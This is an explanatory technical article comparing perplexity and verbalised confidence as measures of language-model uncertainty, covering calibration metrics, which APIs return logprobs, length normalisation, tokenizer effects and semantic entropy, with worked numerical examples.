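# Perplexity and verbalised confidence as measures of language-model uncertainty, and why they do not share a scale

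## Uncertainty scores and who can compute them

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It often answers factual questions correctly, but its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, so researchers attach an uncertainty score to an answer to indicate how far a reader should trust it. Two such scores are widely used. Perplexity comes from the probabilities a model gives to the words of a text. It is 1 when every word has probability 1, and it has no upper limit. Verbalised confidence is the number or phrase, such as "80%", that a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct.

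The choice between perplexity and verbalised confidence often depends more on access than on the research question. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its internal probabilities. An API-only model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider decides what users receive besides text. Studies that cover both kinds of model sometimes report perplexity for open-weight models and verbalised confidence for API-only ones.

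### How a model assigns probabilities

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. From the text so far, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A selection rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text.

The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard formula, which written out is

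p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Longer answers have smaller products, so researchers usually average over the length of the text, and perplexity is one way to express that average.

Interfaces that return token probabilities give them as logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 100%, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. In an example from OpenAI's developer tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o mini sorts news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model answered "Art" with a logprob of −0.028, a probability of 97.23%. The runner-up, "Sports", had a logprob of −4.278, or 1.39%.

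### Three meanings of uncertainty

Whether 97.23% can fairly be read as "the model is 97% sure" depends on what "sure" means, because at least three things are called uncertainty.

Token probability is spread over possible wordings. In the same tutorial, GPT-4o mini was given the fragment "My least favorite TV show" to complete, and it assigned 49.25% to "is" and 49.25% to "My". The first token continues the sentence, while the second apparently starts it over. Almost all of the uncertainty was about the form of the reply, not about any fact. Wording also affects the probabilities of factual answers. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability even though they give the same answer.

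Uncertainty can also mean the chance that the answer is wrong, however the model words it. Users want to know this chance, but a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer can still be wrong. OpenAI gave GPT-4o an article about Ada Lovelace and asked whether it held enough information to answer certain questions in full. One question was about the concepts Lovelace built with Charles Babbage, which OpenAI chose because the article covers it only in part. The model answered "True" with 99.59% probability. OpenAI comments that this figure measures certainty in the classification and does not show that the classification is correct.

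A model may be uncertain because it does not know a fact. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the established distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more training data or better document retrieval could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input itself, as when a question has several valid answers or omits necessary context. They recommend retrieval or further training for epistemic uncertainty and abstention for aleatoric uncertainty, and point out that the standard metrics do not separate the two.

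Spread over possible wordings, chance of error and lack of knowledge can differ even in ordinary cases. A model that predicts a fair coin toss will be wrong half the time without lacking any fact it could have learned. A model that has absorbed a common misconception does lack the relevant fact, yet it may show no spread and state high confidence. Token probabilities bear most directly on the spread over wordings, while a question about the chance of being correct is, at least as worded, about error. Neither measures knowledge by definition, so using either to support a claim about knowledge requires further argument.

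### Calibration and ranking

Researchers test a confidence score by comparing it with how often the answers are correct. A score is calibrated if 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Calibration describes a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

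To see how the usual metrics work, suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Score A is 99% for four of the answers, 95% for another four and 90% for the last two. Scores B and C have different values for the same answers.

| Answers | Correct | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 99% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 2 | 95% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| **ECE** | | 0.364 | 0 | 0 |
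| **AUROC** | | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For score A, the gaps are 1, 45 and 90 percentage points and the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the ECE is 36.4 points, or 0.364, which is very poor. A user who accepted every answer with at least 90% confidence would accept all ten, including the four wrong ones.

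AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties conventionally counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Under score A, the correct answer has higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in the other four, so the AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92. Score A therefore ranks the answers well, although its confidence values are badly wrong. Score B has the same ranking, and so the same AUROC, but its confidence values are accurate.

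Score C has the opposite flaw, because it gives every answer the model's overall accuracy, which brings the ECE to zero but makes the score useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to this weakness of ECE and contrast it with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower Brier scores are better, and here they are 0.34 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.24 for C. They also warn that ECE depends on how the researcher groups the answers, a choice that papers rarely justify. If a single group covers everything from 90% to 100%, score A's ECE falls from 0.364 to 0.356, and the effect can be greater with larger and messier data.

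AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it works with any number that rises or falls with confidence, including perplexities and percentages. ECE and the Brier score need a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator is willing to treat as the probability of being correct, so they can use a stated "80%" directly but not a perplexity of 7.

### What access allows

A researcher who has a model's weights can score any text by feeding it in and recording, at each position, the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. The text can be the model's own answer or a sentence that someone else wrote. For example, a researcher can compare the probability of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" with that of the same sentence about Sydney.

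An API may return probabilities only for the tokens the model generates. These are enough to compute the perplexity of the model's own answer, but not of a fixed statement, because the model will seldom produce that statement word for word. Some interfaces also list the most likely alternatives at each position, which helps when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. For longer text the lists soon stop helping, because each one depends on the tokens the model itself has already written. If the API returns only text, the obvious option is to ask the model for its confidence.

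### What the current APIs return

Whether OpenAI provides logprobs depends on the model and its settings. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the general chat interface can return the logprob of each output token along with up to 20 alternatives per position, though support differs between models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states in its entry for 3 September that GPT-6 Astra does not support logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the guide to the model family, says developers must remove any request for logprobs unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which switches off the reasoning that a model generates before its visible answer. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this setting, which implies that they still return logprobs when reasoning is off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have it. The changelog entry that announced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17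 November does not mention logprobs, so it is less clear whether these two newest models return them.

A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction on reasoning models back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. Access has also been patchy with reasoning off. In spring 2026, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the logprob of the chosen token, but three produced a server error when users requested two or more alternatives. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 had begun to work with 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These are users' reports, and the faults may since have been fixed. Computing the perplexity of a model's own answer requires only the logprob of each chosen token, not the alternatives.

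Switching reasoning off to obtain probabilities means measuring the model in a configuration that may answer less well than the one most people use for difficult questions. The older models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their mini versions, avoid this problem, but OpenAI will shut them down on 14 January 2027.

Google has moved in the same direction, although the evidence is thinner. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced logprobs for output tokens on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and demonstrated them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A later post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* (J_Kvt), reported that the feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but returned nothing on the newer models. A reply in the thread confirmed that 3.X models no longer return logprobs and described this as "WAI" (working as intended).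 That reply is weaker evidence than official documentation and does not cover Gemini 4.

Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request for logprobs as "ignored" and the corresponding response field as "always empty". This describes only the compatibility layer. Anthropic directs developers to its native interface for the full set of features, but its examples of those features (PDF processing, citations, thinking and prompt caching) do not include logprobs.

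None of these documents describes a current way to score text that the user supplies. OpenAI's chat interface returns logprobs for output tokens, and none of its listed parameters extends them to the prompt. The closest alternative was an older endpoint, described in OpenAI's *Create completion*. Its "echo" option returns the prompt with the completion, and another option returns logprobs, but the page does not state that these cover the prompt's tokens. The endpoint served three old models, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled for shutdown on 28 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the endpoint as unsupported for that model. On this evidence, a researcher needs open weights to compute the perplexity of a fixed statement.

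Developers' publications do not make up for the missing access. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed technical reports and model cards for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They call the review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

A researcher who compares the leading API-only models with open-weight ones will therefore probably end up with two kinds of number, as happened in the benchmark ComparisonQA. Suppose the open-weight models have an average perplexity of 7 on a set of factual questions, and the API-only models state an average confidence of 85%. The perplexity is calculated from the probabilities of particular strings of tokens, while the stated confidence is itself generated text. The two figures are not on the same scale, so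 it is unclear what a difference between them would show.

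## How perplexity is computed from token probabilities

Before computing perplexity, a researcher has to choose the scored text and the scoring context. The scored text is the exact string whose token log-probabilities are averaged. The scoring context is the text that comes before that string when the model assigns those probabilities. It is usually a question, sometimes with instructions or examples. The same string can have a different perplexity in a different context.

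### The calculation

The program feeds the context and the scored text into the model and records the logprob of every token in the scored text, leaving out the tokens of the context. It averages these logprobs, reverses the sign and exponentiates. For a context x and a scored text y of n tokens, with natural logarithms,

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/n) · [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)] )

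The three tokens in the earlier answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their logprobs are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, which average −0.341. Reversing the sign and exponentiating gives a perplexity of 1.41. Calculating it without logarithms gives the same result. The product of the probabilities is 0.36, its cube root is 0.711, and 1 divided by 0.711 is 1.41. Programs use logarithms because the product for a long text soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

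| Quantity | Calculation | Value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole text | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.36 | 0 to 1 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −log 0.36 | 1.02 | 0 upwards |
| Negative log-likelihood per token | 1.02 / 3 | 0.34 | 0 upwards |
| Token score (geometric mean) | cube root of 0.36 | 0.711 | 0 to 1 |
| Perplexity | 1 / 0.711 | 1.41 | 1 upwards |

All five numbers come from the same three probabilities, but their names sometimes vary between papers. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "perplexity" for the length-normalised negative log-likelihood. Taken literally, that definition gives 0.34 here, not 1.41. A published "perplexity" below 1 must be a different quantity from the one defined above.

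A perplexity of 1.41 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice between 1.41 equally likely options. Perplexity has no upper limit, so it is not a percentage. The calculation does not compare the text with the truth, so perplexity is not a probability of error. Neither is 1 − 0.711 = 0.289, although the token score of 0.711 looks more like a confidence.

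The token score is not a probability. Suppose a model can give four different two-token answers, each with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Each answer has probability 0.25 and a token score of 0.5, so the four probabilities add up to 1 but the four scores add up to 2, more than the probabilities of distinct answers can total. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, dropped the per-token average as their confidence index partly for this reason.

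*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for a class of decoder-only Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. If such a model predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that it predicts wrongly.

Perplexity describes one text, while entropy over possible answers describes the model's whole range of replies to a question. This entropy is the average negative log-likelihood of the replies, each weighted by its probability. If a model gives one answer probability 0.9 and another 0.1, their negative log-likelihoods are 0.11 and 2.30, and the entropy is 0.33. Huang and colleagues also describe semantic entropy, which pools answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.

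Benchmarks usually report averages over many texts, and the result depends on whether perplexities are converted to token scores before or after averaging. Two answers with perplexities of 1.1 and 10 have an average perplexity of 5.55. Their token scores, 0.909 and 0.1, average 0.505, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.98. A few very surprising texts can dominate an average perplexity while barely changing an average token score.

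### Scoring the model's own answer

When perplexity is computed on an answer the model has just written, it measures how much probability the model assigned, token by token, to its own wording. The rules for selecting tokens favour likely ones, so these perplexities tend to be low whether the answer is right or wrong.

The researcher still has to decide which tokens belong to the answer. *I-CALM* (2026) computes the token score over the final answer only, using logprobs from an API. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also isolates the answer within the generated text, and summarises its logprobs in six ways: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. In the example above, the mean is −0.34, the minimum −0.69 and the first token's value −0.11, so the answer looks more or less certain depending on the summary.

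Perplexity separates right answers from wrong ones better on some tasks than on others. Nan, He and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*. The AUROC was 0.694 on school-level word problems and 0.652 on harder mathematics, but only 0.520, barely above chance, on the factual questions of Natural Questions. They reported no perplexity for GPT-4o because they regarded it as a black box, although OpenAI's interface returns the logprobs needed to compute it.

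### Scoring a statement known to be true

A researcher with the weights can instead score a correct answer or a true sentence, whatever the model would have said. The score reflects the probability the model assigns to one particular wording of a fact. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear counterexample to treating this score as a measure of how well the model has learned the fact. The study tested three sizes of OLMo 2, a model family with public training data, on multiple-choice questions written from academic texts in that data. Its measures included the token score of the correct answer.

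| Model | Accuracy | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.5% | 0.632 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 79.8% | 0.297 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.0% | 0.571 |

Judged by the token score, the 13B model would seem to have about half the knowledge of the 7B model, though it answered more questions correctly. Comparisons within one model made more sense. On questions about events after the models' release, the scores fell to 0.282, 0.157 and 0.302, and accuracy fell too. Ye and colleagues had kept only the recent questions that all three models failed in open-ended form, which probably made the drop larger, but scores and accuracy fell at every model size.

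Scoring a true statement on its own doesn't show whether the model gives it a lower perplexity than a false alternative. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" may have a low perplexity, but "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may have one just as low.

### Choosing between two texts: BrainBench

Scoring two rival texts shows which one the model assigns the higher probability. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark BrainBench on this comparison in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and made a second version of each with different results but the same background and methods. An alteration might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases". Human experts created 200 of these pairs, and GPT-4 generated another 100.

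Each model received the two versions separately, after a prompt that cast it as a neuroscientist. The version with the lower perplexity counted as its choice. On the 200 expert-written pairs, 15 models averaged 81.4% correct, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts and 50% for guessing. Human accuracy rose only to 66.2% when the responses were limited to the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item. The models included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, so these figures are dated and are weak evidence about current systems.

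The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, which suggests that they had also been using the background and methods. They may not process the text as a scientist would, though, because *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) applied the same decision rule and found that models did equally well on scientific text that ran backwards.

Luo and colleagues also used perplexity to measure confidence in BrainBench. They took the absolute difference between the two perplexities, sorted the pairs by it into 20 groups and found that accuracy tended to rise with the difference for every model. They call the models calibrated on this basis, but the test shows only that the differences rank the choices usefully, because a difference in perplexity is not a percentage that can be checked against accuracy.

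*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combined human judgments on the 100 GPT-4-generated pairs with the choices of three Llama 2 chat models. Each team member, human or model, contributed one number to a logistic regression. The number's sign gave the choice and its size gave the confidence, which was a slider rating for the human and the perplexity difference for a model. The regression fitted a separate weight to each team member, so the slider ratings and perplexity differences did not need to share a scale. Adding a human improved every team of models. When the researchers set all confidences to the same size, overall accuracy dropped and adding a human no longer reliably helped.

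The difference between two versions' average logprobs works better than either average alone because much of what the versions share cancels out. Up to the first altered word, both versions have the same tokens in the same context, so their logprobs are identical. If the versions are the same length, these tokens add nothing to the difference. Later words can contribute because they follow a different claim. Technical vocabulary and an unusual style can raise perplexity even when the model has no gap in knowledge, but they affect both versions about equally.

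Luo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience publications. The perplexities of the correct abstracts shifted consistently, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but accuracy improved by only 3%. Part of the shift evidently reflected familiarity with the material and did not affect which abstract the model chose.

The cancellation is incomplete. A model may still assign a lower perplexity to the altered version because its phrasing is more common. The size of the difference also depends on the starting perplexity. A 5% increase adds 0.4 to a perplexity of 8 but 1 to a perplexity of 20, so comparing the size of these differences between models is unsafe. The effect of an alteration also depends on the length of the text. If an alteration lowers the total log-likelihood by 5, it raises the perplexity of a 100-token abstract by about 5%, but that of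 a 250-token abstract by only about 2%.

### What length normalisation changes

Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens is meant to offset the lower probability of longer texts, but it can reverse the length bias. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, examined translations, summaries and solutions to word problems by Llama 3.1 8B. Uncertainty based on total probability rose with output length, while perplexity fell. Translation quality hardly varied with length, so for translation neither trend reflected a difference in quality.

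Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers "Canberra" as a single token with probability 0.4. The perplexity is 2.5. Now suppose it writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", giving each of the first five tokens probability 0.95 and the last one 0.4. The total probability drops from 0.40 to 0.31, but the perplexity also drops, from 2.5 to 1.22. The model's uncertainty about the city hasn't changed, but perplexity averages over all six tokens, and the five predictable ones bring it down.

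Researchers have proposed several ways to address this. *Functional Entropy* (2026) includes the minimum token probability among its scores. This is 0.4 for both versions of the Canberra answer, but an unlikely, harmless word can also lower it. TokenSAR, described in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), weights tokens by their relevance to the meaning instead of averaging them equally. Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line to score against length and subtract the line's prediction from each score. For tasks in which quality itself varies with length, they add that trend back.

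It is sometimes better not to normalise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers, where the raw values become tiny. Marques and colleagues, who study single-digit addition, sum the logprobs and include a marker for the end of the answer. Without the marker, the score for "2" would also cover cases in which the model goes on to write "20". The marker makes the two answers separate events with proper probabilities that can be compared directly.

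Answer length can distort the evaluation of an uncertainty score as well as the score itself. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared eight uncertainty methods using seven measures of correctness, and the ranking of the methods changed with the measure. Some correctness measures based on word overlap favour short answers, so an uncertainty score that also favours short answers appears to detect errors better than it does.

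### First-token scoring

For multiple-choice questions, researchers often skip the average and use only the probabilities for the first token of the reply, which they expect to be a letter. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.30 at that position, B, C and D a combined 0.10, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.60. The raw confidence in A is 0.30. Many evaluations divide this by the total for the four letters, which gives 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The corresponding single-token perplexities are 1 / 0.30 = 3.33 and 1 / 0.75 = 1.33.

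Both versions, one using raw probabilities and the other normalised ones, appear in papers under the same name. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) computed both for five small open-weight models on five benchmarks with five prompts. The choice changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average. The largest change was for Mistral 7B on a sentiment task, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones.

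The first token may also indicate a different answer from the one the model writes. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which first-token scoring would count as answer A. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, in the worst case among chat models of early 2024, the first-token choice differed from the written answer more than 60% of the time. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when graded by first token and 50.8% when graded by written answer. Mistral 7B scored nearly the same by both methods, at 53.2% and 53.6%.

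The mismatch gets worse when models reason before answering. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for reasoning first but still graded the first character, average accuracy on a science test fell from 79.6% to 14.2%. Accuracy rose to 80.8% when they added "Final answer:" after the same reasoning and let the model choose a letter.

First-token scoring can work well for short factual answers. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) skip any opening punctuation or label and measure how concentrated the probabilities are at the first token with content. They divide the entropy of the 100 most likely tokens by its maximum possible value and subtract the result from 1, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two question sets, the score's average AUROC was 0.820, against 0.793 for a method that samples ten more answers and checks whether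 they agree in meaning. They did not test whole-answer probability, so the result does not show that the first token beats perplexity. The score needs the probabilities of 100 candidate tokens, five times as many as OpenAI's interface returns.

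## What raises perplexity besides not knowing the answer

A model can assign a correct answer high perplexity and still rank it above every alternative it is given. Perplexity reflects the probability of an exact string, which combines how likely the model is to reply in that form, to give that answer and to word it that way.

### Three costs of a correct answer

*Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) separates these influences exactly for multiple-choice questions. It starts from the surprisal of the correct answer in bits, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the answer's probability. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. Dividing the surprisal by the number of tokens and raising 2 to that power gives the perplexity.

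The probability of the correct string is a product of three probabilities, so its cost is a sum of three terms:

−log₂ p(answer) = −log₂ p(any option) − log₂ p(correct option | any option) − log₂ p(this wording | correct option)

The format term measures how unlikely the model is to reply with one of the options at all. The decision term measures how unlikely it is to choose the correct option among them, and the rendering term measures how unlikely it is to use the exact wording.

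Suppose two models are given a question with four options, and the correct option is three tokens long. Each option has only one accepted wording, so the rendering term is zero.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| Probability of all four options together | 0.025 | 0.250 |
| Format term | 5.32 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Decision term | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
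| Total cost | 5.64 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Perplexity | 3.68 | 1.71 |

Both models assign the correct option 80% of the total probability they give to the options, so ranking the options shows no difference between the models. Model A has more than twice the perplexity because it would usually reply in another form, perhaps a full sentence.

Schaeffer and Koyejo measured the terms on 49 released models of roughly a billion parameters from two collections, TokSuite and TokEval. Within each collection, the developers had trained nearly the same network with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested the models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, scored once on the option's letter and once on its text. For each combination, they fitted a line to show how much the decision term changes as the total loss per byte varies between tokenizers.

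On answer text, the slopes ranged from 0.03 to 0.46, so when a change of tokenizer adds 1 bit to the total, the decision term typically rises by 0.03 to 0.46 bits and the format term by the rest. These slopes are not shares of the variation, and they can be negative. On the letters of GPQA, a hard science test, one slope was −0.07 because the decision term tended to fall slightly as the total rose.

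Accuracy correlated more strongly with the decision term than with the total cost on two of the three benchmarks for which the paper reports both correlations. Across TokEval's 24 tokenizers, the rank correlation with accuracy on ARC-Easy, a school science test, was −0.89 for the decision term and −0.37 for the total cost. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, the correlations were −0.94 and −0.81. On MMLU they were about equal, at −0.43 and −0.47.

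The decision term also reflects things other than knowledge. HellaSwag had the highest slope, 0.46, which may be because people wrote its correct endings and an older language model wrote the wrong ones. A model that predicts human prose well therefore favours the correct endings whether or not it follows the passage. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the passage, 95% of the slope remained in TokEval.

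All of this applies to similar networks with different tokenizers. The decision term may well account for more of the difference between a small model and a much larger one.

Redesigning the score would not remove the rendering term. Suppose two models give every answer the same probability but split it differently among the possible wordings. If people word their answers as the first model does, any score that is best only for the true distribution of text must rate the first model higher, while a score that ignores wording must rate the two equally. Schaeffer and Koyejo use this to prove that no score can have both properties.

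### Rare names

An unusual name can also raise the perplexity of a free-standing statement more than not knowing the fact does. Suppose two statements have ten tokens each. The first is about a well-known city, and the model doesn't know the fact, so the fact token has a probability of 0.01 and the other nine have 0.9 each. The second is about a person whose unusual name takes up three tokens, each with a probability of 0.01. The model knows this fact, so the fact token and the remaining six have a probability of 0.9 each.

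| | Unknown fact, common name | Known fact, rare name |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fact token | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Tokens at 0.01 | 1 | 3 |
| Tokens at 0.9 | 9 | 7 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 5.55 | 14.55 |
| Perplexity | 1.74 | 4.29 |

By perplexity, the model looks far more uncertain about the fact it knows than about the one it doesn't.

Comparing each fact with a false version ranks the two facts correctly. If the false alternative to the unknown fact also has a probability of 0.01, its perplexity is the same, 1.74, which correctly indicates that the model has no preference. If the false alternative to the known fact has a probability of 0.05, perplexity rises from 4.29 for the true version to 5.72 for the false one. The name cancels, as the shared text did in BrainBench, provided that it comes before the fact. A researcher can also move the name into the context and score only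 the answer.

Formatting can have a much larger effect than names. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, measured perplexity on 546 kinds of text. One model had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from one collection and 14 on overlapping academic material from another, a gap too large to be a measure of scientific knowledge. They warn that such differences can come from how the compilers processed the files rather than from the papers' content.

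### Competition between wordings

Every valid wording of an answer takes probability from the others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give much of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. That leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", the correct option, so "Puddle" can get a higher probability.

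Rewording an answer option can change which option a model appears to choose. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When Holtzman and colleagues replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" came out ahead. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's terms, the unusual wording made the decision term worse without changing the model's knowledge.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral phrase, while "Puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0004. "Puddle" has the higher raw probability, but the question made "Whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely and "Puddle" only 10 times.

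With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science test OpenBookQA and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question. On HellaSwag it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. The correction helps most when the options differ in how common their wording is, but it can also discard useful information. These models are at least five years old, so the gains may differ in size for current models.

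*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition between wordings cannot change the model's choice. The top option's lead over the second must be larger than the total probability of all strings outside the list. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20, and strings outside the list have 0.15 between them, adding all 0.15 to the second option would still leave it behind. Competition still affects perplexity in such cases, because any probability that goes to another wording raises the perplexity of the scored one.

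### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead of strings, which avoids the competition between different wordings of the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) computes it by sampling several answers from the model, grouping the answers that imply each other, adding up the probabilities within each group, and taking the entropy of these totals.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.4), "It's Paris" (0.3), "The capital of France is Paris" (0.2) or "Rome" (0.1). The entropy over the four strings is 1.28. Grouping the answers by meaning gives Paris 0.9 and Rome 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 because most of the original uncertainty was about phrasing.

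Measuring semantic entropy takes several samples per question and a reliable way to recognise when two answers mean the same thing. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the best automatic tools for this are language models, the same systems being evaluated. Semantic entropy describes the model's own answers to a question, so it cannot score a fixed statement. It is also zero for a model that always gives the same wrong answer.

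Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a related score that is a percentage. They sample 50 answers, group them by meaning and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 45 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 90%. This score can be calculated from the text of the answers, without access to token probabilities.

### Models with different tokenizers

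Perplexity is also hard to compare between two open-weight models, because it is an average per token and the models may divide the same text into different tokens. Suppose two models each assign a sentence a total probability of 0.36, but the first model's tokenizer splits it into three tokens and the second's into six. The perplexities are 1.41 and 1.19, so the second model looks more certain even though both assign the sentence the same probability.

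Vocabularies also differ in size. GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens, Llama 3 has 128,000 and Gemma 3 has 262,000. A larger vocabulary generally encodes the same text in fewer tokens, but each prediction then covers more text and has more possible outcomes.

*Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) detects false passages by comparing the perplexities of several specialised models, so it has to correct for differences between their tokenizers. It groups tokens into words and keeps the highest perplexity within each word. Averaging would have given lower values to models whose tokenizers split words into more pieces, because the end of a word is easy to predict once the beginning is known. It then rescales each model's values so that the words of the question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes the values comparable only if the question is about equally predictable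 for each model. In most of the 14 languages tested, the method's scores for overlap with human annotations were close to 0.3, roughly what marking every word as false would achieve. The method's output did correlate with the annotations, which marking every word would not, but the results only weakly support the rescaling.

Tokenizers can also cause problems at the start of the scored text. Biderman and colleagues explain that tokenizing the question and answer separately can produce different tokens from tokenizing them together. The model then scores a sequence it rarely saw in training. When a document is too long for a model to read at once, evaluators usually score it in separate chunks. This favours models that can read longer chunks, because fewer tokens lack earlier context.

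### What bits-per-byte repairs

The usual way to correct for different tokenizers is to measure bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of a text's probability divided by the text's length in bytes. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an unaccented English letter takes up one. A text's length in bytes is the same for every model. If the sentence with a probability of 0.36 is 20 bytes long, its negative logarithm is 1.47 bits, or 0.074 bits per byte, under both tokenizers.

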